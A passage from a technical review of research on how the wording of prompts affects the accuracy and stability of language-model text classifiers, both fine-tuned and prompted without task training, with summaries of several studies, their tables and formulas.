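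The kind of rewording also matters. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested logical questions, which require inference more than recall. GPT-5.4-mini was 98.9% accurate on the basic questions but was consistent across all versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. Plain rephrasing caused few of the failures, with scores of 94% to 100%. The model scored only 72.4% on contrapositives, which turn "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". The two forms are logically equivalent, but recognising this takes an extra step of reasoning.

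## Experiments that train a classifier and then reword its prompt

Elazar and colleagues predicted that ordinary fine-tuning would not make a model consistent. A classifier might be an exception, because it gets the same instruction with every text.

Nearly all the experiments below change a model's weights, and most give it a fixed set of labels. They can show how training changes the effect of a prompt's wording, but none compares judgements with facts, so they can't show whether judgements are more stable. Most use tasks with settled answers, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

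### Prompts in few-shot fine-tuning

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how much a prompt contributes when a model also learns from labelled examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on eight tasks, once with a prompt and once with an output layer and no prompt, using training sets that ranged from 10 examples to the full dataset. They then calculated how many more examples the version without a prompt needed to reach the same accuracy, averaged over the accuracy levels that both versions reached. It needed about 3,500 more on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and about 280 more on RTE, a smaller one. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the version with a prompt needed about 420 more.

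Having a prompt usually helped, but the choice of prompt mattered much less. In nearly every experiment, the results for different prompts overlapped, and random variation between training runs was usually larger than the difference between prompts. The one exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where one prompt was clearly better when there were few training examples. Le Scao and Rush also replaced label words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, this was equivalent to losing 150 training examples, with a standard deviation of 252, so the true loss may be zero. With enough training, a model can learn that a name stands for a label.

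Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, removed the instruction. Their "null prompts" contain only the input texts and the gap for the label word. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and ALBERT, another relative of BERT, on 16 examples per label, and repeated this with ten random samples.

With RoBERTa, null prompts scored higher than handwritten ones on four of the eight tasks and lower on the other four. Accuracy on RTE fell from 68.8% to 54.6%, little better than guessing between two labels. It fell from 92.6% to 83.8% on SST-2, the closest of the eight to a judgement task, in which the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. ALBERT's score on BoolQ fell by almost 20 points. Logan and colleagues conclude that the prompt is extremely important only when the weights stay frozen. Their figures show that fine-tuning makes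 a carefully written prompt less necessary, but with so few examples a sensible instruction still helped on some tasks.

Both studies tested each model with the same prompt they had used to train it. They show that the choice among sensible prompts makes little difference when training a classifier, but not that a trained classifier will work as well with a prompt it has never seen.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

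Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, examined whether the meaning of the instruction matters. They wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference and measured how quickly models learned RTE with 4 to 256 examples. Some templates described the task properly, such as by putting "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. Misleading templates described a different task, such as deciding whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as a tip about boiling bonito flakes, and null templates contained only the sentences.

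Every model in the study, from ALBERT (235 million weights) to GPT-3 (175 billion), learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. GPT-3, though, saw its examples in the prompt, and its weights did not change. Misleading templates had mixed effects. T0, a model instruction-tuned on many other tasks, learned as well when the template asked about paraphrase as when it asked about inference, but did worse when it asked about something unrelated. ALBERT did better with the unrelated questions. Null templates were much worse overall, although ALBERT learned nearly as fast with some of them after 32 examples.

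The label words had a larger effect than the instruction. With 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when the labels were swapped, so that "no" meant the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" meant it didn't. Irrelevant or misleading templates with "yes" and "no" as labels often beat proper instructions with "cat" and "dog". A person who understood the instruction would find the proper instructions easier, even with "cat" and "dog", because they would only have to learn which animal stands for which answer.

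T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, had no examples of the task. It still scored 78% when the template contained the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same score as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would always have said yes and scored 52.7%.

These findings make stability hard to interpret. A fine-tuned classifier may give the same answers under every wording because its output no longer depends on what the instruction means. Suppose a company trains a classifier to find hateful posts and later adds a rule to the instruction saying that quoted slurs do not count. If the labels stay the same, the classifier is stable but has failed to follow the new rule. Paraphrases cannot reveal this failure, so an evaluation also needs instructions that change the correct answer.

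Webson and Pavlick reject the simplest version of this explanation, that models ignore their prompts completely. If they did, all the templates would have performed alike, but models learned faster with proper and irrelevant templates than with misleading and null ones. Within each run the models saw the same training examples, so the examples alone cannot explain the difference. These results show that the text of the template affects learning, but not that its meaning does. Punctuation, for instance, had a large effect in irrelevant templates.

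### The same model before and after training

A person with a finished classifier needs to know what happens when the prompt changes after training. Choi tests this directly. For each model, Choi measures instruction sensitivity before training and again after training with instruction T, and takes the difference:

ΔS(T) = S after training with T − S before training

A negative value means that training made the model's score steadier. To compare two training instructions A and B, Choi subtracts one change from the other:

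D = ΔS(B) − ΔS(A)

Both versions start from the same model, so the "before" values cancel and D is the difference between the two sensitivities after training.

Relevance to a search query is a judgement people can disagree about, though usually less heatedly than about hate speech. The training data consisted of 5,000 queries, each with two passages, from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. The short training instruction is to judge whether the passage answers the query. The detailed one adds a definition under which passages that only share the query's topic are irrelevant. GPT-5.5 drafted the ten test instructions, and Choi checked them by hand and finalized the set before testing any model.

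In the test, each model ranked 100 passages per query by how much more probable it made the word "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant passages are at the top of the first ten results. The table gives the standard deviation of this score across the ten instructions, averaged over three training runs for the trained models.

| Model | Before training | After training with the short instruction | After training with the detailed instruction |
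|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

In the two smaller Qwen3 models, training reduced sensitivity to the instruction by 54% to 71%, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Most of the reduction came from weak instructions improving more than strong ones. Before training, the 1.7B model scored 0.200 when asked "Does the passage answer the query?" and 0.475 with its best instruction. After training with the short instruction, the scores were 0.480 and 0.542.

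The result was different at 8B, where sensitivity fell after training with the short instruction and rose after training with the detailed one. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them is (D = 0.0103, 95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and it had the same sign in all three training runs. A third training instruction, of intermediate length, gave almost the same contrast with the short one. The choice of training instruction therefore affected how sensitive the 8B model became, but the data do not establish whether either instruction made it more or less sensitive than before training.

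The problem may be that the 8B model came to rely on long instructions like the one it was trained with. After training with the detailed instruction, its score on "Does the passage answer the query?" fell from 0.702 to 0.690, while its score on a test instruction that spells out the decision over several sentences rose from 0.719 to 0.745. But the training instructions differ in strictness as well as length, and Choi does not attribute the effect to either. Gemma showed a contrast in the same direction that could be due to chance, and Mistral showed none.

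Model size mattered at least as much as training. Without training on the task, the 8B Qwen3 model had the same average score (0.710) as the 4B model trained with the detailed instruction, and its sensitivity was slightly lower. A small fine-tuned classifier may therefore be no more stable than a larger model that wasn't trained on the task. None of the models in this experiment has more than 9 billion weights, so the results don't show how training affects much larger ones.

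nDCG@10 depends only on the order of the passages, so it can also miss changes in the labels. If a new instruction made the model stricter about every passage by the same amount, many labels would change from relevant to irrelevant while the ranking stayed the same. A low sensitivity in the table is therefore more reassuring for someone building a search engine than for a researcher who needs the labels.

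### Product relevance and the scoring procedure

Choi's second task, product search, does use labels. A product counts as relevant only if it is exactly what the query asks for, so substitutes and accessories do not count. On this task, training with either of two instructions seemed to make the 8B Qwen3 model more sensitive under free generation, but not clearly so under forced choice. Average accuracy rose from about 65.6% to between 67% and 67.5% under both procedures. Choi reports no significance test for this comparison.

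Sensitivity rose partly because the two training instructions were also among the ten test instructions, which was not the case in the passage experiment. Under free generation, the model trained with the first instruction was 70.3% accurate when tested with it, but averaged 66.8% with the other nine. Calculated from accuracies averaged over training runs, the standard deviation across those nine fell from about 0.012 before training to 0.008 after it. Leaving out the other training instruction for the model trained with it still gives a rise, from 0.012 to 0.015, so familiarity with the training instruction explains only one of the two increases.

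If a fine-tuned classifier does best with the exact prompt it was trained with, including that prompt in the test makes the classifier look more accurate and less stable. Leaving it out shows how well the classifier works with other people's wording.

### Where one template fails

In *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning*, Meng, Cao and Pottinger (2025) found a case where training with one prompt left a model badly dependent on that prompt. The model's task is to choose a label from a list to describe what a table column contains. For a column containing London, Boston and Seattle, for example, the right label is "Location". Most columns have a settled answer, but the lists are long, with 91 labels in the SOTAB dataset and 78 in VizNet.

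They trained models on one template and tested them on that template and two others, a clear paraphrase and a rambling version full of fillers such as "um" and "I guess". They measured performance by F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels, and weighted each label's F1 by how common the label is. The table shows F1 on SOTAB, multiplied by 100, for FLAN-T5 XXL, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights. "One template" and "three templates" refer to LoRA training on 2% of the labelled columns.

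| Test template | Before training | One template | Three templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training template | 47.2 | 73.0 | 75.1 |
| Clear paraphrase | 43.3 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
| Rambling version | 38.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |

Training on one template raised all three scores by more than 25 points but did not close the gaps between them. Meng and colleagues conclude that such training does not solve the problem of wording, but their figures suggest it may help slightly. With 2% of the columns, they compared the training template with the two others for three models on two datasets. The gap was smaller after training in 10 of these 12 comparisons, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point.

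The worst failure came from training all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on the complete SOTAB training set with one template. The model's F1 averaged 58 points lower on the two new templates than on the training template. It had the capacity and the data to learn the task thoroughly, but it learned the task in a form that depended on the prompt.

Choi's 8B models showed no effect this large, but the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Meng and colleagues used 91 labels instead of two, updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and trained on far more examples. Their templates also differ in order as well as wording, since the training template lists the labels before the column's values and both new templates list them after. The model may have learned to rely on the labels' position. A test that changed only the instruction would not reveal this.

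Training on several templates prevented much of the drop in F1 caused by rewording the prompt. In the experiment with Llama, Meng and colleagues used three templates but only a third of the columns, so the number of training prompts stayed the same. F1 on the clear paraphrase returned to about the level of the training template, and F1 on the rambling version was 33 points higher than after training on one template. In the smaller-scale experiments with LoRA, no model's F1 varied by more than 3.3 points across the three test templates.

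Two features of the design may exaggerate the benefit of varied wording. Each of the three training templates came with a different sample of values from the column, so the model also saw more of the data. And the two added templates list the values before the labels, as both new test templates do, so the model had already seen that order in training, though not the test wordings.

### One wording or many

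PAFT (Wei et al., 2025) uses a larger variety of wordings. A commercial language model writes paraphrases of the instruction, and training switches from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Sadrieh (2026) tested this schedule alongside other ways of training on one or many wordings in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, but did not use PAFT's own paraphrases.

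Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, using prompts that people had written for each, and tested them on 11 datasets from kinds of task the models had not trained on. These tasks have settled answers and include natural language inference, telling word senses apart and choosing a plausible end to a story. The thesis is therefore evidence about changing a model's weights through instruction tuning, but not about a classifier trained for its own task.

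Unlike Choi, Sadrieh looks at how much the result for each individual text depends on the wording. The analysis compares two quantities. The *local span* is the difference between the best and worst score that a text receives under any wording, averaged over all texts. The *global span* is the difference between the average scores of the best and worst wordings. They give

interaction share = 1 − (global span / local span)

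If one wording is best for every text and another is worst for every text, the interaction share is zero. In the earlier example of five texts and three wordings, three texts changed label, so the local span was 0.6. Each wording got four texts right, so the global span was zero and the interaction share was 100%.

Across Sadrieh's models and test datasets, the share averaged 54%. It was above 70% for WiC and for ANLI, a difficult set of inference problems, but only 15% for HellaSwag, where a few prompts did badly on almost everything. A report that gave only the average scores of the best and worst prompts would therefore miss more than half of the variation for individual texts. Choosing a better prompt can also solve only part of the problem, because a prompt that improves the result for one text may worsen it for another. However, the share includes isolated changes that follow no pattern,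 so 54% does not imply that each wording suits a recognisable kind of text.

The table compares several ways of training. The first number is the average score, from 0 to 1, for how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. The second is the variance of that score across wordings for the same text (lower is better). The variance covers only texts that the model answers correctly, or nearly so, under at least one wording, because a model that was wrong every time would otherwise score well on it. The row for one wording averages three runs with different prompts.

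| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 0.482 / 0.128 | 0.517 / 0.136 | 0.634 / 0.036 | 0.536 / 0.032 |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 0.522 / 0.114 | 0.548 / 0.124 | 0.658 / 0.031 | 0.599 / 0.033 |
| Many wordings, one at a time | 0.540 / 0.115 | 0.539 / 0.124 | 0.649 / 0.029 | 0.580 / 0.033 |
| Many wordings with a consistency penalty | 0.521 / 0.124 | 0.511 / 0.143 | 0.655 / 0.022 | 0.569 / 0.036 |
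| Many wordings with merged gradients | 0.500 / 0.067 | 0.541 / 0.056 | 0.643 / 0.026 | 0.550 / 0.034 |

Training on many wordings shuffled together raised the average score of all four models. It reduced the variance by only 9% to 14% in three of them and did not reduce it in Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh advises treating Qwen3 8B's results with caution because training left its output layer unchanged. Only the smaller Llama model had a higher average score with PAFT's schedule, which uses one wording at a time, than with shuffling.

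These gains are much smaller than those Meng and colleagues report, probably because the tests measure different things. Meng and colleagues tested models on the task they had trained them for. When Sadrieh similarly used new examples of the training tasks and familiar prompts, the advantage of many wordings over one was also larger. It seems easier for a model to learn that certain wordings of certain tasks are equivalent than to ignore wording in general.

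The results for the consistency penalty, PPCL, support the same conclusion. PPCL penalises a model when its probabilities for the same example differ between wordings, much like the penalty that Elazar and colleagues applied to facts. For both Llama models, it made the probabilities more alike across wordings than any other method did on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN, which is designed to make the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar, never clearly beat shuffling either.

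Model size affected the variance more than any of these methods did. After shuffled training, the variance was 0.114 and 0.124 in the two small models, and 0.031 and 0.033 in the two large ones. Sadrieh gives no figures for the models before training, so the thesis does not show whether training reduced their sensitivity.

### Conflicting gradients and how to merge them

Sadrieh explains the modest effect of many wordings in terms of gradients. A gradient specifies in which direction and how strongly to change each weight to reduce the loss. If a batch contains the same examples in several wordings, each wording produces its own gradient, and ordinary training averages them.

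For 57% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings produced gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, and Sadrieh suggests that it weakens in later layers because they depend less on the exact words.

The 57% is well below what chance would produce. The datasets had about five usable wordings on average, and if the directions for each weight were random, at least two of five would differ 94% of the time. The average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The wordings mostly push the model the same way, but they push many individual weights in opposite directions.

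To deal with the conflicts, Sadrieh adapted a method for combining separately trained models. The adapted version, Prompt-TIES, has three steps:

1. In the gradient for each wording, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up what remains across the wordings. The sign of the sum decides whether the weight should go up or down.
3. Average only the entries with that sign and ignore the rest.

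Suppose four wordings give a weight the gradient entries 0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.01, and the first step removes the last one. The remaining entries add up to 0.5, which is positive, so only the positive entries, 0.6 and 0.2, are averaged, giving a merged entry of 0.4. An ordinary average of all four would be about 0.13. A second version, Prompt-DARE, removes 20% of the entries at random, enlarges the others to compensate, and then continues in the same way.

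In the two small models, Prompt-TIES cut the variance to about half that of shuffled training, while the average score fell by 2.2 points for Llama and 0.7 points for Qwen3. Prompt-DARE reduced the variance by a similar amount but gave Llama a lower average score. Merging made the answers to individual texts steadier, but it hardly changed the gap between the best and worst prompts. For the small Llama model, the average score still ranged from 0.30 with the worst prompt for each dataset to 0.59 with the best.

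Sadrieh examined the six questions about causes and effects on which the small Llama model's answers had varied most after shuffled training. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. This choice of questions also favours Prompt-TIES, because answers that vary as much as possible under one kind of training are likely to vary less under another.

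The benefit did not extend to the two 8B models. On Llama, the consistency penalty gave lower variance than merging, and on Qwen3, merging was no better than shuffling. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, whose small trained matrices may not line up in a way that allows entry-by-entry merging. But both 8B models used LoRA and the two smaller models had all their weights trained, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of LoRA and model size.

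## Experiments on classifiers with no training on the task

Many people label texts with a language model by describing the task in a prompt, without fine-tuning the model. The prompt's wording affects the labels more here than it did with the classifiers in the last section, because the model has to get the task, the permitted labels and their meanings from the prompt, or fill the gaps with what it learned earlier.

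In the experiments below, models choose from a fixed set of answers without fine-tuning for the task. Most of the tasks are judgements, such as naming the emotion in a text, though some studies include multiple-choice factual questions. The results show how much prompt wording matters without task training, but they are weak evidence on whether factual answers or judgements are more stable.

### Emotion labels as sentences

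An ordinary classifier treats its labels as numbers ("anger" might be label 3), so it cannot assign an emotion that was missing from its training data. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, avoided this by reusing models trained for natural language inference. As in the earlier example of anger, the text is the premise and each label is written as a hypothesis that the premise may or may not entail, so adding a label only requires a new sentence. For reports of emergencies, one hypothesis was "The people there need shelter".

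A label can also have several hypotheses. Plaza-del-Arco, Martín-Valdivia and Klinger (2022), in *Natural Language Inference Prompts for Zero-shot Emotion Classification in Text across Corpora*, average over them:

score(e | x) = Σ p(h, x) / n, with the sum over the n hypotheses for emotion e

Here p(h, x) is the model's probability that text x entails hypothesis h, and the emotion with the highest score becomes the label. In the paper's example, the text is "I won a trip to Greece in a competition", and the hypotheses are "This person feels angry", "This person feels happy" and "This person feels sad". If the model gave these hypotheses probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.02, the label would be joy. If joy also had the hypothesis "This person feels blessed", with a probability of 0.75, its score would be 0.85.

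They tested three models on three collections of English text. The first contains tweets, labelled by a hashtag the writer added, such as #anger. The second contains blog sentences labelled by annotators, and the third contains people's descriptions of events that made them feel a particular emotion. The table gives F1 scores for DeBERTa, the best of the three models, averaged with equal weight for each emotion.

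| Hypothesis for joy | Tweets | Blogs | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| "joy" | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| "This text expresses joy" | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| "This person feels joyful" | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| A dictionary definition of joy | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| "joy" and synonyms | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| "This text expresses", with synonyms | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| "This person feels", with synonyms | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
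| Average over all seven | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on the collection | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

No wording was best for every type of text. Among the four wordings without synonyms, the emotion's name alone did best on tweets, "This person feels" on blogs and "This text expresses" on events. The other two models showed the same pattern, apart from one tie. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggest that the name alone suits tweets because it resembles a hashtag. Dictionary definitions did badly, probably because some were vague. For example, the definition for sadness describes emotions felt "when not in a state of well-being", which also fits anger and fear.

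Averaging over all seven wordings scored within 0.04 of the best wording on every collection, and the user doesn't have to choose between them. But the average was not clearly better than the individual wordings. Four of the seven beat it on blogs, and "joy" with synonyms also stayed within 0.04 of the best result on every collection. However, a user without labelled data could not have known that this wording was a safe choice.

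Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also calculated the score of an ideal combination that picks the right label whenever at least one wording produces it. On events, its F1 was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the best single wording. A gap this large means that the wordings often succeed on different texts, although one of the seven will sometimes produce the right label by chance.

### Stable rankings and unstable labels

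If one wording is reliably better than the others, a researcher can find it once and reuse it. Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024) tested this for emotion classification, and also compared English prompts with translated ones. They used the same seven kinds of wording, six multilingual models and texts in 18 languages. On the collection that covers all 18, English prompts scored 0.025 higher on average than prompts translated into the language of the text.

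They compared rankings of the seven wordings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of wordings that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Seven wordings form 21 pairs. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree.

| Collection | Between languages | Between models | Between models, without one outlier |
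|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Joy (Facebook posts, 18 languages) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| de/enISEAR (events, German and English) | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| EmoEvent (tweets, Spanish and English) | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.52 |

The best wording for one language is usually a good choice for another, but it may be a poor choice for a different model. The model that differs most from the others was trained on about 500 datasets instead of the usual inference data. Noise may explain part of the remaining disagreement between models, since each language's ranking averages over six models, whereas each model's ranking in the two smaller collections covers only one language because Bareiß and colleagues left out the English texts for this comparison.

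Even a perfectly stable ranking of prompts does not mean that the labels are stable. Suppose wording A is right on 60 of 100 texts and wording B on 55 in every language. Tau is then 1, yet A and B may give different labels for anywhere from 5 to 85 of the texts. Conversely, if seven wordings give almost identical labels, tiny differences in score can reorder them completely and produce a tau near zero.

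Bareiß and colleagues give German examples in which the predicted label changed with the language of the prompt. For a text about being promoted, a model predicted shame with English hypotheses and joy with German ones. For a text about the end of a holiday, it predicted sadness with the English hypotheses and joy with the German ones. Bareiß and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

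Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The models that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used have at most about 750 million weights, and without training on the task they fell far short of a fine-tuned classifier. Few people would choose such a model today if they could prompt a general one.

### Prompts that leave out the task

A general model can take a classification task directly as an instruction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists and humanities scholars, gives the example "Classify the student's goal as specific or vague". The model continues the text, and only the two labels are useful continuations. According to the guide, rephrasing the instruction can change the output, sometimes substantially.

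The size of the change may depend on how much the prompt leaves out. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that many studies reporting high sensitivity used very short prompts, often modelled on those in the original GPT-3 paper. These underspecified prompts leave out the task instruction, the permitted labels, or both. Pecher and colleagues argue that these omissions account for much of the sensitivity that others have attributed to the models.

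One of their minimal prompts for judging a film review is the review followed by "All in all, the film was". A model could reasonably continue with "great" or "too long", since nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". A full prompt names the task, lists the two options and usually includes an instruction to use only those. For multiple-choice questions, even the minimal prompts include the possible answers, but not an instruction to reply with a letter.

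They wrote or collected ten prompts of each kind for seven datasets. Three are for classifying texts: SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), AG News (four news topics) and ISEAR (seven emotions). The other four contain multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, school science and common sense. They tested five models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. To get an answer, they either compared the probabilities of the label words or let the model write a response and searched it for a label.

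Full instructions helped most on the multiple-choice questions. The average spread in accuracy was 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and 2 to 3 points across the full ones, although average accuracy rose by only about 3 points. On the text-classification datasets, full instructions often raised accuracy and reduced the spread, but with many exceptions.

On AG News, every model did worse with full instructions than with minimal prompts when the researchers compared label probabilities. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B also did worse on the other two text-classification datasets, and in some cases accuracy varied more across the full prompts than across the minimal ones. Most of these failures occurred in models without instruction tuning. Pecher and colleagues suspect that small or old models handle longer instructions poorly, and that AG News is unusual in some way. Its minimal prompts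 may happen to suit its labels, since "The news article is about" leads naturally to "sports" or "business", whereas "the film was" rarely leads to "positive".

Another weakness of the comparison is that the ten minimal prompts for a dataset differ from one another more than the ten full ones do. For ISEAR, one minimal prompt ends with "The underlying emotion seems to be" and another with "Reading this, one might feel". The ISEAR labels record what the writer felt, which may differ from what a reader feels. Someone who describes hurting a friend may feel guilty, while a reader may feel angry. Nearly all the full prompts for ISEAR list the same seven emotions and end with the same "Sentence" and "Emotion" headings. The full prompts' narrower spread may therefore come partly from their similarity, as well as from the instruction and the list of labels.

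The same problem affects comparisons with knowledge probing. A fact query such as "Seinfeld premiered on" is a minimal prompt, and "Thursday" is a sensible continuation. A study that compared such queries with fully specified classification prompts could find the classifier steadier only because its prompts were more complete.

### What the label probabilities reveal

To see why minimal prompts do badly, Pecher and colleagues looked at the probability of each label word before comparing the labels with each other. With minimal prompts, these probabilities ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³¹, and the label words were almost always in the less probable half of the model's vocabulary. The most probable words were unrelated to the labels.

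The usual scoring method hides this because it compares only the permitted labels. If "positive" has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and "negative" has 10⁻¹⁰, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 91% and 9%. The model appears confident, even though it would almost never have written either word. A change of wording that alters these tiny probabilities can easily reverse their order.

Full instructions made the label words much more probable. Across prompts, the average probability of the label words also correlated with accuracy, with correlations of 0.757 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.532 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.337 for Llama 2 13B. A user can calculate these probabilities without labelled examples and use them to identify bad prompts, but only roughly. The squared correlations imply that the probabilities account for about 57% of the variation in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B but only 11% for Llama 2 13B.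 Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, did well on SST-2 even though its label probabilities were low.

Pecher and colleagues also tested whether a model holds information about the right label that does not reach its output. They ran labelled texts through the model with each prompt, recorded the numbers each layer produced, and trained a small classifier on each layer's numbers to predict the label. They call this linear probing, but they used a classifier that can also learn curved boundaries because a linear one did worse than chance in the later layers.

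On SST-2 and AG News, these classifiers did almost equally well with minimal and full prompts. On ISEAR, they did better with full prompts, and on the multiple-choice questions, minimal prompts lowered their accuracy by about 10 points on average. For easy tasks, the information seems to be present in the model whatever the prompt, and an incomplete prompt mainly prevents the model from expressing it as a label. For harder tasks, the prompt also changes how the model processes the text. But a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn part of the task itself, so its success does not prove that the language model had already reached the answer.

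A model's processing can also be unstable when its output is stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* breaks a model's output score down into the joint effects of groups of input words. Small changes to the prompt could alter these effects severely even when the answer stayed the same.

### Adding examples to the prompt

Adding two solved examples per label was the most consistent remedy that Pecher and colleagues tried. It raised accuracy and reduced the spread more than any other, especially in instruction-tuned models. With these examples the classifier is no longer zero-shot, but its weights are unchanged. Solved examples had a similar effect on Llama 2's recall of facts in the BELIEF experiments, so the benefit is not specific to classification.

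When a prompt is minimal, examples supply the missing information about the task and its labels. If they help mainly for this reason, they should help less when the instruction is already complete. Consistent with this, adding examples to full prompts did not significantly change the distribution of the label words' probabilities. Accuracy still improved, however, so the examples must also help in some other way.

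Calibration was nearly as effective as examples. This method runs the prompt with an empty text to measure which labels the model favours, then corrects its later scores for that preference. On Llama 3.1 8B, calibration scored 1.5 points higher than examples on SST-2 and 8 points lower on AG News. Combining calibration with examples helped little more, probably because they correct the same problem. Another published remedy, adding many meaningless "unknown" tokens to the prompt, often made the results worse, sometimes below chance.

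Using the instruction-tuned version of a model also raised average accuracy, by about 1 to 15 points with minimal prompts and 6 to 21 points with full ones. Pecher and colleagues caution that some of this increase may come from instruction tuning on data that included the test questions.

### Complete prompts that still disagree

Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that a complete prompt does not guarantee stable labels. The experiments of Errica and colleagues show how labels can still vary. They use three sets of prompts, all of which list the permitted labels. The first set gives only the list, the second adds a detailed description of each label, and the third instead adds one solved example per label. Within each set, only the task description changes, in 30 versions with the same meaning.

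The table gives their sensitivity score, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning steadier labels. TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, CB and RTE are inference tasks, DBPedia has 14 categories of things, and WoS has seven research fields.

| Dataset | Llama 3 70B: list | Llama 3 70B: descriptions | Llama 3 70B: examples | Mixtral: list | Mixtral: descriptions | Mixtral: examples |
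|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.095 | 0.223 | 0.182 | 0.166 |
| CB | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.203 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| RTE | 0.157 | 0.213 | 0.048 | 0.195 | 0.176 | 0.046 |
| DBPedia | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.069 |
| WoS | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.142 |

For scale, a TREC question has a sensitivity of about 0.14 if 28 wordings produce one label and two produce another. The scores are averages, so they can combine many questions whose label never changes with a few on which the wordings split evenly between labels.

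Detailed descriptions made Llama 3 more sensitive on three of the five datasets but almost eliminated Mixtral's sensitivity on CB. One example per label lowered sensitivity in seven of the ten comparisons, consistent with Pecher and colleagues' findings. With these examples, GPT-4o, the most capable model in the study, performed very well on all five datasets.

Errica and colleagues then looked at the ten TREC questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive. All ten asked for a date, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The correct label was "Number", but the prompt did not explain that dates counted as numbers. After the researchers added a sentence saying so, the share of correct labels for these questions across all 30 wordings rose from 51% to 86%.

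The original prompt was complete by the standard of Pecher and colleagues, since it described the task and listed the labels. But it did not define the boundary between labels, so small changes in wording could change the decision. The researchers wrote the extra sentence for these ten questions and tested it on the same ones, so the improvement shows that a definition can fix a known problem, but not how well the method works on problems nobody has noticed. The boundary of a label like "hateful" is much harder to define in one sentence.

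### Equally accurate prompts, different answers

Even when prompts include solved examples and perform equally well, a text's label may still change from one prompt to another. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested 15 few-shot instructions for ANLI, a difficult inference dataset, on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights and on their instruction-tuned counterparts. They measured how often the labels from two instructions agreed using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, and counted only texts that the model labelled correctly with at least one of the two.

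Some instructions were about equally accurate but produced very different answers. Answers from three of the 15 agreed well with one another and poorly with those from the rest, although both groups included some of the most accurate instructions. A researcher who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were more consistent.

Weber and colleagues then varied the instruction together with eight other features of the set-up, including the number of examples and the balance of labels among them. Across 1,536 combinations, large models' scores ranged from below chance to 67%. The instruction for the text to be classified had by far the largest effect, while the wording of the instructions attached to the solved examples hardly mattered. The effects of several other choices depended on which instruction the model received. Calibration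 helped in the 2026 experiments, but here it lowered average accuracy in all but the smallest model.

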